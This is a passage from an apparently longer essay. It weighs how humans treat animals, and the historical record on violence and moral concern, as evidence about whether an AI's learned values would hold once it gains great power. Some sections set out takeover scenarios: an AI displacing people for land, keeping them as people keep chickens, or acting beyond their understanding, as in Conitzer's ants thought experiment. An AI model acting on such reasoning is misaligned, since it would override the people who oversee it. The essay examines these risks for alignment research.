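People killed 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, or about eleven for every human being, according to United Nations data compiled in Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). The number rose by 1.85 percent in a year, while the human population grew by 0.87 percent. Most of the animals were chickens. Ducks came second at 4.2 billion, more than sheep, pigs and cows combined. The count leaves out some deaths, such as those of male chicks that egg producers kill because they will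 never lay eggs (Our World in Data, *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*).

Fish are harder to count, because governments report catches by weight. *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024) divides the recorded tonnage of each species by the estimated weight of one fish. The total excludes illegal catches and fish that crews threw back. In 2010, more than half of the wild-caught fish went into fishmeal and oil. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar method for fish farms and reports a nine-fold increase in the number killed since 1990. Fishcount, where Mood works, has since extended the series and also covers crustaceans such as shrimp.

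| Animals | Period | Killed or caught per year |
|---|---|---|
| Land animals | 2024 | 87.9 billion |
| Farmed fish | 2022 | 133 billion (range 86 to 181 billion) |
| Farmed crustaceans | 2022 | 630 billion (range 310 to 950 billion) |
| Wild-caught fish | 2000–2019 average | 1,100 to 2,200 billion |

Adding these rows together wouldn't measure suffering, because nobody knows how much a shrimp feels, if anything. The evidence of feeling is stronger for fish. According to Mood and Brooke, fish detect painful stimuli and also appear to feel bad when they do. Most fishing crews don't stun fish before killing them.

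Nobody regularly tracks how many farmed animals live in factory farms. Sentience Institute, a research group, estimates the share at 74 percent of farmed land animals and virtually all farmed fish, but warns that the first figure relies heavily on a source with unclear methods. *Factory Farming* (2025), by World Animal Protection, a charity that campaigns against the practice, gives a figure of 76 billion animals for 2020, which would be almost all of the roughly 80 billion land animals killed that year. The gap between the two estimates shows how poor the global data are. American data are better, and Our World in Data uses them to estimate that 99 percent of US livestock were in factory farms in 2022.

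### Wild animals

In 2018, Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated that livestock made up 60 percent of the total weight of the world's mammals, people 36 percent and wild mammals 4 percent. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) gives nearly the same figures, with 59 percent for livestock and pets, 36 percent for people and 5 percent for wild mammals. The world's dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals combined.

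*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined. Since then, the wild total has fallen by more than half, while people and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes.

Estimates of the total mass of wild mammals are very uncertain. Critics used a method that gives 55 million tonnes for 158 species, more than twice the usual figure for all wild land mammals. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Santini et al* that this method implies unreasonably large populations. Even with the critics' number, the wild share of mammal mass rises only to roughly 8 percent.

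Large-animal populations began to decline long before modern farming. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* links this decline to the spread of people rather than to changes in climate. Nobody knows exactly how many animals there were beforehand, and according to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, the media and environmental groups have largely ignored this uncertainty.

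Biologists measure extinction in species lost per million species per year. *A review of recent and future marine extinctions* gives a natural rate of between 0.1 and 1 for fossil marine invertebrates. Most estimates of today's rate on land run from 0.1 to 100, but one reaches 260. That estimate is based on the assumption that as many as 260,000 of the two million known species have died out in 500 years (260,000 ÷ (2 million × 500) = 260 per million). Some biologists think it is too high.

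Confirmed losses are much smaller. *Circling the drain* reports that just under 700 vertebrate species have died out in 520 years. With about 70,000 vertebrate species in total, that is about 19 extinctions per million species per year, still far above the natural rate. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found that 102 plant and animal genera (groups of closely related species) had died out in 500 years, and that such losses have slowed.

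Islands have suffered most. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* reports that 3.1 percent of land vertebrate species that live only on islands have died out since 1500, compared with 0.3 percent of other land vertebrate species. Another 34 percent of the island species are threatened. According to *Forty years later*, species may now be disappearing at the second-fastest rate in half a billion years, though the total number lost is still very small. People have greatly reduced wild populations but have so far wiped out only a small share of species.

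### The record on the other side

People have also given things up for animals. Whalers killed nearly three million large whales in the twentieth century. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from 1986. Norway, Iceland and Japan have hunted commercially since then, but on a far smaller scale. The total mass of marine mammals is still about 70 percent lower than in the 1850s, despite a moderate recent increase. Some populations have recovered much more. Humpback whales in the western South Atlantic had fallen to about 450 by the 1950s, and Alexandre Zerbini and colleagues (2019) estimate that there are now about 25,000, close to the number before whaling. The moratorium was easier to agree on because whalers had already killed most of the whales worth hunting, and many of the countries that voted for it had no whaling industry left to protect.

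By 2024, governments had protected 17.6 percent of the world's land and 8.4 percent of its oceans, and they have promised to reach 30 percent of both by 2030. Some of this protection is little more than legal status. Kendall Jones and colleagues found in 2018 that about a third of protected land was under intense human pressure. But conservation works in many places. Friederike Bolam and colleagues (2021) estimated that it had prevented 28 to 48 extinctions of birds and mammals since 1993.

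Laws protect some farmed animals too. Since 2012, the European Union has banned the barren battery cage, though it still allows larger cages that give each hen an area slightly bigger than a sheet of office paper. In 2021, the European Commission promised to propose a ban on these larger cages by the end of 2023, but missed the deadline. In 2018, about 63 percent of California's voters approved a law against selling eggs from caged hens. But the main American law on humane slaughter doesn't cover chickens, which are the great majority of the land animals that Americans kill.

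Few people in rich countries avoid meat altogether. In Gallup's 2023 poll, 4 percent of Americans called themselves vegetarian and 1 percent vegan, and the share of vegetarians had been slightly higher in 1999. In India, by contrast, 39 percent of adults said they were vegetarian in a large Pew Research Center survey published in 2021. Large numbers of people can evidently learn to avoid meat if they grow up in a society that teaches it.

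### What people say and what they buy

In a 2023 survey for the European Commission, 84 percent of Europeans said that farmed animals should have better protection. In a 2017 American survey, 75 percent of adults said they usually buy products from humanely treated animals. This can't be true if anything close to 99 percent of American livestock live in factory farms, unless most buyers consider the conditions there humane.

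Ethicists have thought more than most people about whether eating meat is wrong. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed American professors and found that 60 percent of ethicists rated regularly eating mammal meat as morally bad, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 percent of the ethicists said they had eaten mammal meat at their previous evening meal, which wasn't much lower than the 45 percent among professors outside philosophy.

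In a later experiment with 1,332 university students, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) had some discussion groups study the ethics of eating meat and others study charitable giving. Afterward, 43 percent of students in the meat groups agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 percent in the charity groups. The discussions also changed what students bought with their campus dining cards. The share of purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat groups and stayed at 52 percent in the charity groups, though the data covered only a few weeks after the class.

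Eating meat can also affect what people believe about animals. Steve Loughnan and colleagues (2010) gave 108 students either beef jerky or cashew nuts and then asked them which animals deserved moral concern. Those who had eaten the beef chose fewer. A desire seems to influence the judgment that ought to restrain it, as in Turner's example of the woman who tells herself that a gold laptop will help the economy.

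Acting on concern for animals often costs little. William Matthews and Daniel Sumner (2015) compared housing systems at one commercial farm and found that cage-free eggs cost about 36 percent more to produce than eggs from caged hens. If a dozen eggs from caged hens cost a dollar to produce, someone who eats 280 eggs a year would pay about 8 dollars more a year to cover the difference (280 ÷ 12 × 0.36). Shops often charge a larger premium, but it's still a small sum for most people in rich countries, many of whom buy the cheaper eggs.

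Yet a majority of Californians voted to make everyone pay the premium. Economists call this the vote-buy gap. It may not be hypocrisy, because a shopper who switches to cage-free eggs pays the whole premium and helps perhaps one hen, while a law helps millions and makes competitors pay too. Purchases alone therefore make people look more indifferent than they are.

### Whether people are indifferent to the weak

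The bleakest reading of this record is that humans with enough power don't value the weak at all. One critic of shard theory similarly argued that people aren't very aligned with beings much less powerful than themselves, such as animals.

Most people seem to care about farmed animals a little, but cheap food usually outweighs that concern. Complete indifference can't explain why voters accept higher egg prices or why students bought less meat after one reading and one class discussion. But the scale and persistence of the killing suggest that the concern is weak. Most people in rich countries could live well without meat and know roughly where it comes from, and the experiment with beef jerky suggests that they adjust their beliefs to fit their habits.

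This isn't much comfort. The dog lover's neighbors escaped the kennels only because her other values together outweighed her love of dogs. Most shoppers care about hens, but not enough to pay more for eggs. An AI that cared about people that much would have some real kindness, but people could still live very badly.

Survival isn't a good measure here either. The chicken is the most numerous bird in the world, so it has done very well by Cannell's measure of genetic success. MIRI counts any survivors as success, but if an AI kept people the way people keep chickens, billions would survive and the outcome would still fail the minimal standard.

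### Whether harm falls as kindness gets cheaper

On a more hopeful reading, hardly anyone wants animals to suffer, and their suffering is a by-product of making food cheaply. It should therefore decline as people grow richer and inventors find harmless substitutes. Consistent with this, Germany banned the killing of newly hatched male chicks in 2022, after companies had developed machines that can identify the sex of an embryo inside the egg.

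So far, people have mostly used rising incomes to buy more meat rather than meat from animals that lived better. In China, the meat supply rose from under 5 kilograms per person in 1961, at the end of a famine, to over 60 around 2020. Clare Whitton and colleagues (2021) studied 35 countries and found that meat consumption rises with national income only up to about 40,000 dollars per person. In Germany, meat consumption fell from about 61 kilograms per person in 2018 to about 52 in 2022.

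People can eat less meat by weight and still kill more animals. If a cow yields 250 kilograms of meat and a chicken yields 1.7, replacing the beef from one cow with chicken means killing about 147 chickens. According to Faunalytics, the number of cows killed per person has leveled off worldwide, while the number of chickens keeps rising. Rethink Priorities forecasts that the number of farmed animals killed will grow by roughly 270 percent in the decade to 2033. That count includes insects, so much of the growth may be in animals that feel little or nothing.

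Whaling shows that a substitute for an animal product may not protect the animal, because technological progress can also make killing it cheaper. Kerosene began to replace whale oil in lamps in the 1850s, but whalers killed far more whales in the following century than they ever had before. Steam engines and explosive harpoons made the hunt cheaper, and manufacturers found new uses for the oil, such as margarine.

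The most direct test would be cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells without slaughter. *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships* cites a projection that it could free up to 99 percent of the land now used. The first cultivated burger, in 2013, cost about 330,000 dollars. Singapore allowed sales in 2020 and the United States in 2023, but only tiny amounts have reached customers. Investment fell from more than a billion dollars in 2021 to about 140 million in 2024. By the end of 2025, seven American states had banned sales, at least temporarily, and many of the politicians behind the bans said they were protecting ranchers.

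Meat alternatives might not replace beef even if they matched its price. Peter Slade (2018) asked Canadians to choose between burgers and told them that all the burgers tasted the same. He estimated that at equal prices 65 percent would buy beef, 21 percent a plant-based burger and 11 percent a cultivated one, while the rest would buy nothing. The choices were hypothetical, and people often come to like a food once it's familiar. But if these answers are right, most people wouldn't give up beef for the animals' sake even if the alternatives tasted the same and cost no more. They seem to value real beef itself, or distrust the alternatives.

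The hopeful reading therefore explains some of the record and probably not all of it. It also suggests that even slight kindness might be enough for an AI to leave people one planet, since an AI that could use the resources of a whole galaxy would give up almost nothing by doing so. But a cost of only 8 dollars a year was enough to keep many hens in cages.

### Whether a few people who care are enough

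In the discussion of Turner's essay, a vegan answered the critic who had brought up animals by saying that an existence proof needs only one case, so the average shopper may not matter. Some people do care about beings far weaker than themselves, the vegan said, and researchers should find out how they came to. Developers need to make only one artificial mind that cares about people, not align a whole civilization with its animals, and they can copy whatever works.

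This seems right as an argument for studying such people, but it doesn't prove that learned values survive empowerment. Most vegans have never had great power, which is the same gap that appeared in the three-property test. Many don't keep to their diet even without power. In 2014, Faunalytics researchers surveyed more than 11,000 Americans and estimated that 84 percent of people who become vegetarian or vegan later go back to eating meat. Power might help, since many people give up because the diet is inconvenient, and a very powerful vegan could have any food she liked without harming an animal.

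The emperor Ashoka was unusual in having both concern for animals and great power over them. He wrote in one inscription that his kitchens had once killed many thousands of animals a day and now killed only two peacocks and sometimes a deer, and he promised to spare even those. Another inscription lists species that his subjects must not kill. His case is good evidence that a person can learn to care about animals and keep caring while ruling an empire. But the animals were never a threat to him, and nobody knows how well his officials enforced the rules.

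Pet owners have nearly unlimited power over a few animals. A dog can't report its owner, and the neighbors rarely see what happens indoors. Most owners still feed their dogs, pay for their medical care and grieve when they die.

But dog breeding also shows that people who love dogs can harm them by optimizing them. Many people find flat faces adorable, and breeders have selected for flatter and flatter ones, so that many of these dogs now struggle to breathe. Dan O'Neill and colleagues (2022) compared the veterinary records of 2,662 English bulldogs in Britain with those of about 22,000 other dogs, and found that the bulldogs had about twice the odds of at least one disorder. That same year, the closely related French bulldog became the American Kennel Club's most popular breed. Pope thought it very unlikely that someone who loves dogs would fill the universe with tiny dog faces. These breeders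 did nothing so extreme, but they seem to have acted out of affection when they pursued a feature people like until it hurt the dogs.

People who care about animals also disagree about what to do for them. To save the native species of the Galápagos Islands, conservationists shot well over 100,000 goats, many of them from helicopters. Someone who cares about each individual animal might have spared the goats and let giant tortoises die out. Some philosophers, such as Jeff McMahan, think there would be a moral reason to end predation if people could do so without causing greater harm. Anna and Clare similarly both love dogs but want different lives for them. A person with total power might care deeply about animals and still treat them in ways that horrify many other people who care about them.

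### What the comparison with AI assumes

The comparison puts a powerful AI in humanity's position and people in the position of animals. Parts of it fit badly. Most of the animals in the statistics die because people want to eat them, and an AI would not want to eat people. Wild animals may be a better guide, since they declined mostly because people wanted the land for something else. An AI that wanted land for power stations and computers could displace people in the same way without wishing them harm.

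Humanity also isn't a single agent. A farmer who gives hens more space may lose customers to one who doesn't, so how farmers treat hens partly reflects competition rather than what they would otherwise choose. A single AI with no rivals wouldn't face that pressure, though several competing AIs might.

Unlike hens, people can also explain what they want, propose a trade or point out that those with power over them are breaking their own principles. Being able to talk might make people much harder to ignore, but it didn't protect the people whom conquerors overpowered.

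The greatest difference between this case and AI is that animals had no say in what humans came to value. People choose the data and rewards that train an AI, test its behavior and can discard a version they dislike. The record is therefore evidence of what happens when weak beings depend on a powerful one that nobody trained to care about them. It is much weaker evidence about a powerful being that the weak ones trained to care about them. Experiments on language models are starting to test how well people can do this training.

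Dogs are perhaps the closest thing to an exception, because they live with people and influence how people feel about them. But dogs did most of the adjusting. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues (2019) dissected the faces of dogs and wolves and found that dogs have a well-developed muscle for raising the inner eyebrow, which wolves mostly lack. It gives dogs a sad, childlike look that people find hard to resist. People might one day do well under a powerful AI by becoming what it likes, as dogs did with people, but few would call that a success for human values.

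### Humans who serve ants

Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on cooperation between AI systems, considers a case in which the weaker side shaped the values of the stronger one. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he imagines that ants made humans loyal to them and asks what the ants could have told those humans to do. He admits that the analogy is unrealistic, since ants could never have done this, while people create AI. But he is interested only in what success would look like, so he assumes that the ants got the kind of loyalty they wanted.

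Conitzer writes seven short memoirs by such humans. In one, the humans do only jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They never study disease, so when one breaks out they can't help, and the colonies collapse. In another, the humans have more freedom, and they want the satisfaction of killing anteaters near an ant colony. They build vast anteater farms and release the anteaters beside colonies in order to kill them, and sometimes an anteater eats many ants before it dies. The ants can't understand what an anteater farm is. Conitzer thinks people might never find out what a superintelligence had done to them, although they usually describe such failures as ones they could have foreseen.

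Tighter rules prevent the farms but also most of the help. If humans are allowed to study freely but act only in the old ways, they identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it. If they are allowed only to give information, they can tell ants where food is but can't explain infection. If they are allowed to act on their own theories, as long as ants would recognize the action, they lead infected ants away from the colony. They still can't use a fungicide, and many colonies die.

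In the last two memoirs the humans have much more freedom. In one, they must never alter an anthill but may do anything else to protect it. They spread through the galaxy and fill other planets with laboratories to keep the ants on Earth safe. The ants never learn that other planets exist. In the other, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop quickly. Its members disagree about this, and Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that could understand it would no longer be much like an ant.

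Conitzer concludes that none of these arrangements is completely satisfactory. The galaxy of laboratories looks better by the minimal standard of safety, because the ants survive and nobody rules their daily lives. But it fails the demanding standard, because the ants miss nearly everything the universe could have offered them. He allows that people might settle for something like this, but thinks they should admit what they would be giving up.

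How far the argument applies to people depends on how much more intelligent than them an AI would be. Ants can't learn what a fungus is, but people have learned about germs, atoms and galaxies that their ancestors had no words for. If a superintelligence could, with enough patience, explain its plans to people, they could accept some and refuse others. Conitzer thinks this is possible but sees no reason to be confident about it, and points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century.

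Many loving dog owners are already in the council's position. A dog at the vet resists both the injection that will save its life and the operation that will stop it from having puppies. It can't understand either, so its owner has to guess which it would have agreed to.

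## Declining violence and widening moral concern

Over the centuries, people seem to have become better at respecting what others want. They no longer burn heretics or hold public slave auctions, and Europeans murder each other far less often than their ancestors did. Over the same period, people became richer, better informed and much more powerful. Optimists can treat this history as a long test of whether people keep their learned values as they gain power. If power ruined values, people should have treated one another worse as their power grew, but by many measures they treated one another better.

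### The case that violence declined

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known version of this argument in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). In an article from the same year, *Taming the devil within us*, he puts Europe's homicide rate at about 40 per 100,000 people a year in the fourteenth century and 1.3 at the end of the twentieth.

War deaths also fell after 1945. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why, despite the headlines, the world is a safer place* gives worldwide rates of 300 per 100,000 people during the Second World War, 30 around the time of the Korean War and less than 20 in the Vietnam era. In a talk, Pinker put the 2005 rate of battle deaths at about 0.3.

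Governments became less cruel too. Around 1820, English law allowed the death penalty for more than 200 offenses, and by 1861 only a handful remained. Slavery was legal in much of the world for most of recorded history. The last country to abolish it, Mauritania, did so in 1981. The International Labour Organization still counted about 28 million people in forced labor in 2021. Pinker answers this kind of objection in *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, arguing that a secret crime that everyone condemns is very different from an open institution that everyone accepts.

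Pinker argues that human nature includes motives for violence, such as revenge and the desire for dominance, and faculties that restrain them, such as empathy, self-control and reason. He attributes the decline in violence to historical changes that favored restraint, rather than to people evolving to be gentler. Police and courts took over the punishment of wrongdoers, so people had less need for private revenge. Trade gave people a reason to keep their neighbors alive. Women gained influence. As the Harvard Gazette (2011) reported, Pinker also credits literacy and travel, which led people to consider other points of view, and education, which encouraged them to see violence as a problem to solve rather than a contest to win.

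### Deaths per person

Most of Pinker's figures are rates. He argues that a larger population contains more potential murderers and despots, so if the number of victims stays the same while the population doubles, something must have improved.

Dividing deaths by population works well for homicide but less well for war, because governments start wars and the number of governments doesn't rise in step with the number of people. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, points out that dividing by world population assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen bloodier. The world's population grew about sixfold between 1823 and 2003, so if wars had killed the same number of people every decade, the death rate per person would have fallen by about five sixths without anyone becoming less warlike. The rate is the right measure of a person's risk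 of being killed, but a poorer guide to how willing people were to fight.

Small societies pose a similar problem. If a raid kills two members of a band of 50, the band's death rate for that year is 4,000 per 100,000, which hardly any modern country has ever reached. The anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt, quoted on the blog Vridar (2019), object that Pinker ignores differences in population size when he compares such societies with states.

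Even measured per person, the record isn't a simple decline. Holden Karnofsky's *Has violence declined, when large-scale atrocities are systematically included?* (GiveWell, 2015) calculates a death rate for each century from a list of the hundred deadliest wars, massacres and oppressive regimes in history. The list is by the same author as the one Pinker used. The table compares some of Karnofsky's results with the homicide rate in Europe. The last homicide figure is Pinker's, for the end of the century.

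| Century | Worst atrocities, worldwide | Homicide, Europe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15th | 20.8 | 41 | 61.8 |
| 16th | 30.4 | 19 | 49.4 |
| 18th | 33.3 | 3.2 | 36.5 |
| 20th | 81.1 | 1.3 | 82.4 |

All the numbers are deaths per 100,000 people a year. The totals are rough because they apply Europe's homicide rate to the whole world. Karnofsky thinks early records missed many murders and small wars, so overall violence probably did fall, but he isn't sure. Averaged over the twentieth century, the two world wars and the regimes of Stalin and Mao alone killed about 50 people per 100,000 a year, which is close to the homicide rate in the most murderous countries today.

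The older figures depend heavily on uncertain estimates. Pinker used an estimate of 36 million deaths for a rebellion in eighth-century China, which would make that century the bloodiest of all. The historian who supplied the number later cut it to 13 million, and with that figure the century no longer stands out. The totals also include famines that governments caused or made worse, which not everyone would call violence.

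Karnofsky suggests that the power to kill moved from individuals to states. Ordinary people became much safer from their neighbors, but the few who controlled governments could kill on a much larger scale. This shift matters more than the average rate of violence for judging whether learned values can be safely given power.

### Why a long peace proves little

Many people have mistaken a few peaceful decades for a trend. *Forecasting* (2020) quotes the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who wrote in 1857, 57 years before the First World War began, that wars had long been growing rarer and that his country had recently gone nearly forty years without one.

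War deaths are heavy-tailed, like the differences in values that made Clare lose almost everything when Anna chose from a million options. Clauset illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights varied the way war deaths do, with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimeters tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them in random order would see thousands of tiny people and might conclude that giants no longer existed.

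*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) applies this reasoning to 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million came 93 years apart on average. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of going 70 years without one is e^(−70/93), or about 47 percent, so the decades after 1945 need no special explanation. In *No peace in our time?*, a forum discussion of the paper, one critic objected that a larger population should suffer more big wars if people are equally violent. Cirillo and Taleb also scaled each conflict to today's population, and conflicts that killed the equivalent of 10 million people then came about 52 years apart. At that rate, the chance of a 70-year gap is about 26 percent, which is still unremarkable. The critic concluded only that the paper had failed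 to disprove the long peace.

Cirillo and Taleb also argue that the average death toll of past wars understates the danger, because the record probably doesn't include the worst war that could happen. They estimated how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger, and assumed that no war could kill more people than are alive. For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, scaled to today's population, the recorded average is about 18 million deaths, and they estimate that the true average is about 37 million.

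Clauset asks how long the peace would have to last to count as evidence that war has declined. He studied the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, counting a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. He then simulated many alternative histories that kept each war's actual starting year but drew its size at random from the actual sizes, so wars had no tendency to become smaller over time. About 62 percent of these histories contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the one after 1939.

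He next extended the postwar pattern of one large war every 12.8 years into the future. The pattern would have to continue for about 100 years after 2003 before 95 percent of simulated histories were bloodier. Even with no large wars at all, reaching that threshold would take only a few decades less. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any given century is about 43 percent.

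Large wars are so rare that even a real improvement would be hard to detect, and Clauset says his results rule out only a dramatic one. He also suggests that peace in Europe may have coincided with more wars in Africa and Asia, so the world total could have stayed steady despite large changes in both directions.

### Whether people became less willing to fight

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller looked for several kinds of long-term decline in conflict and found none. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes his finding that the typical rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half.

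He was more alarmed by how easily small wars grow. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports his finding that a war that has killed 1,000 soldiers has about a 2 percent chance of becoming as deadly for combatants as the First World War, and that this chance hasn't fallen. If states keep fighting about 50 wars a century, there is a 13 percent chance that at least one war in the next hundred years will kill more than 1 percent of humanity in battle.

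The economist Michael Spagat accepts that states didn't steadily become less likely to start conflicts, but finds the rest of Braumoeller's case weak. Braumoeller compared the sizes of wars before and after the Second World War, couldn't show that one part of the pattern had changed, and concluded that the whole pattern was the same. Spagat objects that failing to detect a difference isn't evidence that there is none, especially with few wars to compare. He also objects that the most frightening forecasts concern wars hundreds of times larger than any in the data.

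Other researchers have looked for the year that best divides the record into two periods. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) analyzed wars of all sizes and found that 1950 was the most likely turning point toward smaller wars. An earlier version of their analysis, described in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, picked 1965. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019) found changes around 1910 and 1950, and others in the 1830s and 1994. Spagat and a colleague also found a shift in 1950, but only when they divided deaths by world population, according to the *Hemoclysm Working Paper*. These studies give reasonable evidence that the typical war became less deadly after the mid-twentieth century, but much less evidence about the very largest wars, which cause most of the deaths.

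In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker answers that he never predicted an end to major war and was describing a decline that had already happened. He cites evidence beyond the death counts. Rich countries had shortened military service, spent less of their income on armies, and stopped planning wars against one another, and hardly any country still conquered territory. He also points out that slave auctions and human sacrifice don't follow the statistics of war, and that nobody expects them to return suddenly after a century without them.

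His last point is good, and the statistical critics have no real answer to it because they study only war. But one of his examples of a war that had become less likely was a Russian invasion of Europe, and in 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine and claimed to annex four of its regions. One war can't refute a claim about probability, but this one weakens the argument that conquest had almost disappeared.

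Pinker said in a lecture that the decline had reversed only for civil wars (Harvard Gazette, 2015). By 2025 it had reversed more widely. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Organized violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025. Of these, 94,700 died in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and 76,500 were civilians, many of them in Sudan, whom armed groups or governments killed deliberately.

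In 2025, battle deaths in conflicts involving states came to about 1.9 per 100,000 people, roughly six times Pinker's figure for 2005 but less than a hundredth of the rate during the Second World War. Both sides of the dispute can fit these figures into their accounts.

### How the moral circle widens

Optimists also point to changes in whom people care about, since violence can decline without people becoming more caring. The *moral circle* is the set of beings whose interests a person or society treats as mattering for their own sake. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that the circle began with concern for relatives and partners, which evolution favored, and that reasoning then extended it. People who defend their conduct to a group need reasons the others can accept, and "because it benefits me" isn't one. Once they admit that their own interests count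 no more than those of others in the group, they struggle to explain why outsiders' interests should count less. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator because it can lead people to conclusions they didn't intend to reach.

If he is right, a very intelligent agent might be expected to care about more beings than people do. But his account starts with people who have to justify themselves to one another. A ruler who answers to nobody has no need to do that, so she could use reason only to get what she wants, and her moral concern might not widen.

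To measure the moral circle, psychologist Charlie Crimston and colleagues (2016) developed the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which asks people to place 30 entities, such as a close friend, a dolphin and a coral reef, within one of four boundaries. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* explains that an entity earns 3 points in the inner circle, 2 in the outer circle, 1 at the fringes and 0 outside. *Moral expansiveness short form* contrasts this graded scoring with Singer's original picture, in which a being is either inside the circle or outside it.

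The total score combines how many beings a person cares about with how much they care about each. Someone who puts ten entities in the inner circle and leaves out the other twenty scores 30, and so does someone who puts all thirty at the fringes, which is roughly how much most shoppers care about hens. These would be very different people for those beings to depend on.

Crimston and colleagues found that people who scored high on their scale of moral concern were more willing to volunteer, and to say they would sacrifice their lives for others, even after allowing for differences in empathy. So the scale measures something real, but it can't show whether moral concern widened over the centuries, because nobody used it before 2016. *The developmental origins of moral concern* found that moral concern widens as children grow up, though it studied children in only one culture and warns that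 medieval children might have developed differently. The finding fits the view that people learn how far to extend their concern.

Circumstances may also change how widely people extend moral concern. *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self* links wider concern to awe, which makes people feel small. Nobody has tested whether feeling enormously powerful narrows it, but if it does, that would weaken the case that learned values can be safely given power.

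Jacy Reese Anthis and Eze Paez (2021) argue that expanding the moral circle to include all sentient beings should be a priority, because a future that excluded some of them could contain suffering on a vast scale. They present evidence that concern for one neglected group makes concern for others more likely. They call for action partly because the circle might otherwise stop widening with animals or digital minds still outside it.

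### Where it has narrowed

The essayist Gwern Branwen objects in *The Narrowing Circle* that believers in a widening moral circle count every new member and overlook those who have dropped out. People in many past societies felt strong duties to their gods and their dead. A Roman household made offerings to its ancestors, and neglecting them was a serious wrong. Most people in rich countries today feel much less obligation to the dead, and many feel none to any god.

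An optimist can answer that the gods never existed and the dead feel nothing, so people corrected a factual mistake rather than becoming less caring. This seems right about someone who just lost their faith. The answer works less well for the unborn, because people who agree on the biology still disagree about whether a fetus has interests that count. Researchers estimate that roughly 73 million abortions take place each year. Someone who gives a fetus the same standing as a child will think the modern world kills on a scale no war has matched, while someone who doesn't will think legal abortion shows growing concern for women. Whether the moral circle has widened overall therefore depends partly on whose standards we use to decide who belongs in it.

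The way people are excluded from moral concern should worry anyone who hopes an AI will keep caring about them. An agent can stop caring about a whole class of beings, without becoming less kind by its own standards, by deciding that they lack whatever makes a being matter. Descartes and some of his followers thought animals were machines, and a superintelligence might come to think something similar about people.

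Moral concern can also narrow quickly. Jews gained legal equality throughout Germany in 1871 and lost their citizenship rights in 1935, within a single lifetime. Pinker responds to such examples by saying that Germany contained both tolerant groups and groups that hated tolerance, and that the intolerant groups murdered members of the tolerant ones. That description is fair, but it also means that the outcome depended on which group held power, even though most Germans' values had probably changed much less than their government's behavior.

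### Better values or better incentives

The same fall in violence can have different causes, and only some of them would protect people from someone with total power. Mark, from the earlier example, weighs his gain from harming someone against the expected punishment and his own aversion. At a 10 percent risk of punishment, he harms the person (10 − 3 − 4 = +3). Any one of three changes would stop him.

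| Change | Mark's calculation now | If nobody could punish him |
|---|---|---|
| Police raise the risk to 50% | 10 − 15 − 4 = −9, refrains | 10 − 0 − 4 = +6, acts |
| Trade cuts the gain from violence to 6 | 6 − 3 − 4 = −1, refrains | 6 − 0 − 4 = +2, acts |
| His aversion rises to 12 | 10 − 3 − 12 = −5, refrains | 10 − 0 − 12 = −2, refrains |

In a country full of people like Mark, any of these changes would end violence, and a historian with only the crime figures couldn't tell which had happened. Only the third would still keep Mark from violence if he became a dictator.

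Pinker's causes of the decline in violence include courts, which raise the risk of punishment; trade, which lowers the gain from violence; and wider sympathy and better reasoning, which make people more averse to cruelty. Spagat reads him as attributing the decline mainly to changes in people's environment, with human nature staying much the same. On that reading, the decline is a success for institutions and is little evidence of what people would do without them. Braumoeller also credits institutions for what peace there has been. He thinks international orders, such as the Western alliance after 1945, mostly keep the peace among their members while making war with outsiders more likely.

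Montreal's police went on strike for a day in October 1969. Robbers raided several banks, crowds looted downtown shops, and two people died. Pinker, then a teenager in the city, has written that the day ended his belief in anarchism. But most residents didn't rob or loot, so fear of the police can't have been the only thing restraining them, at least for that day.

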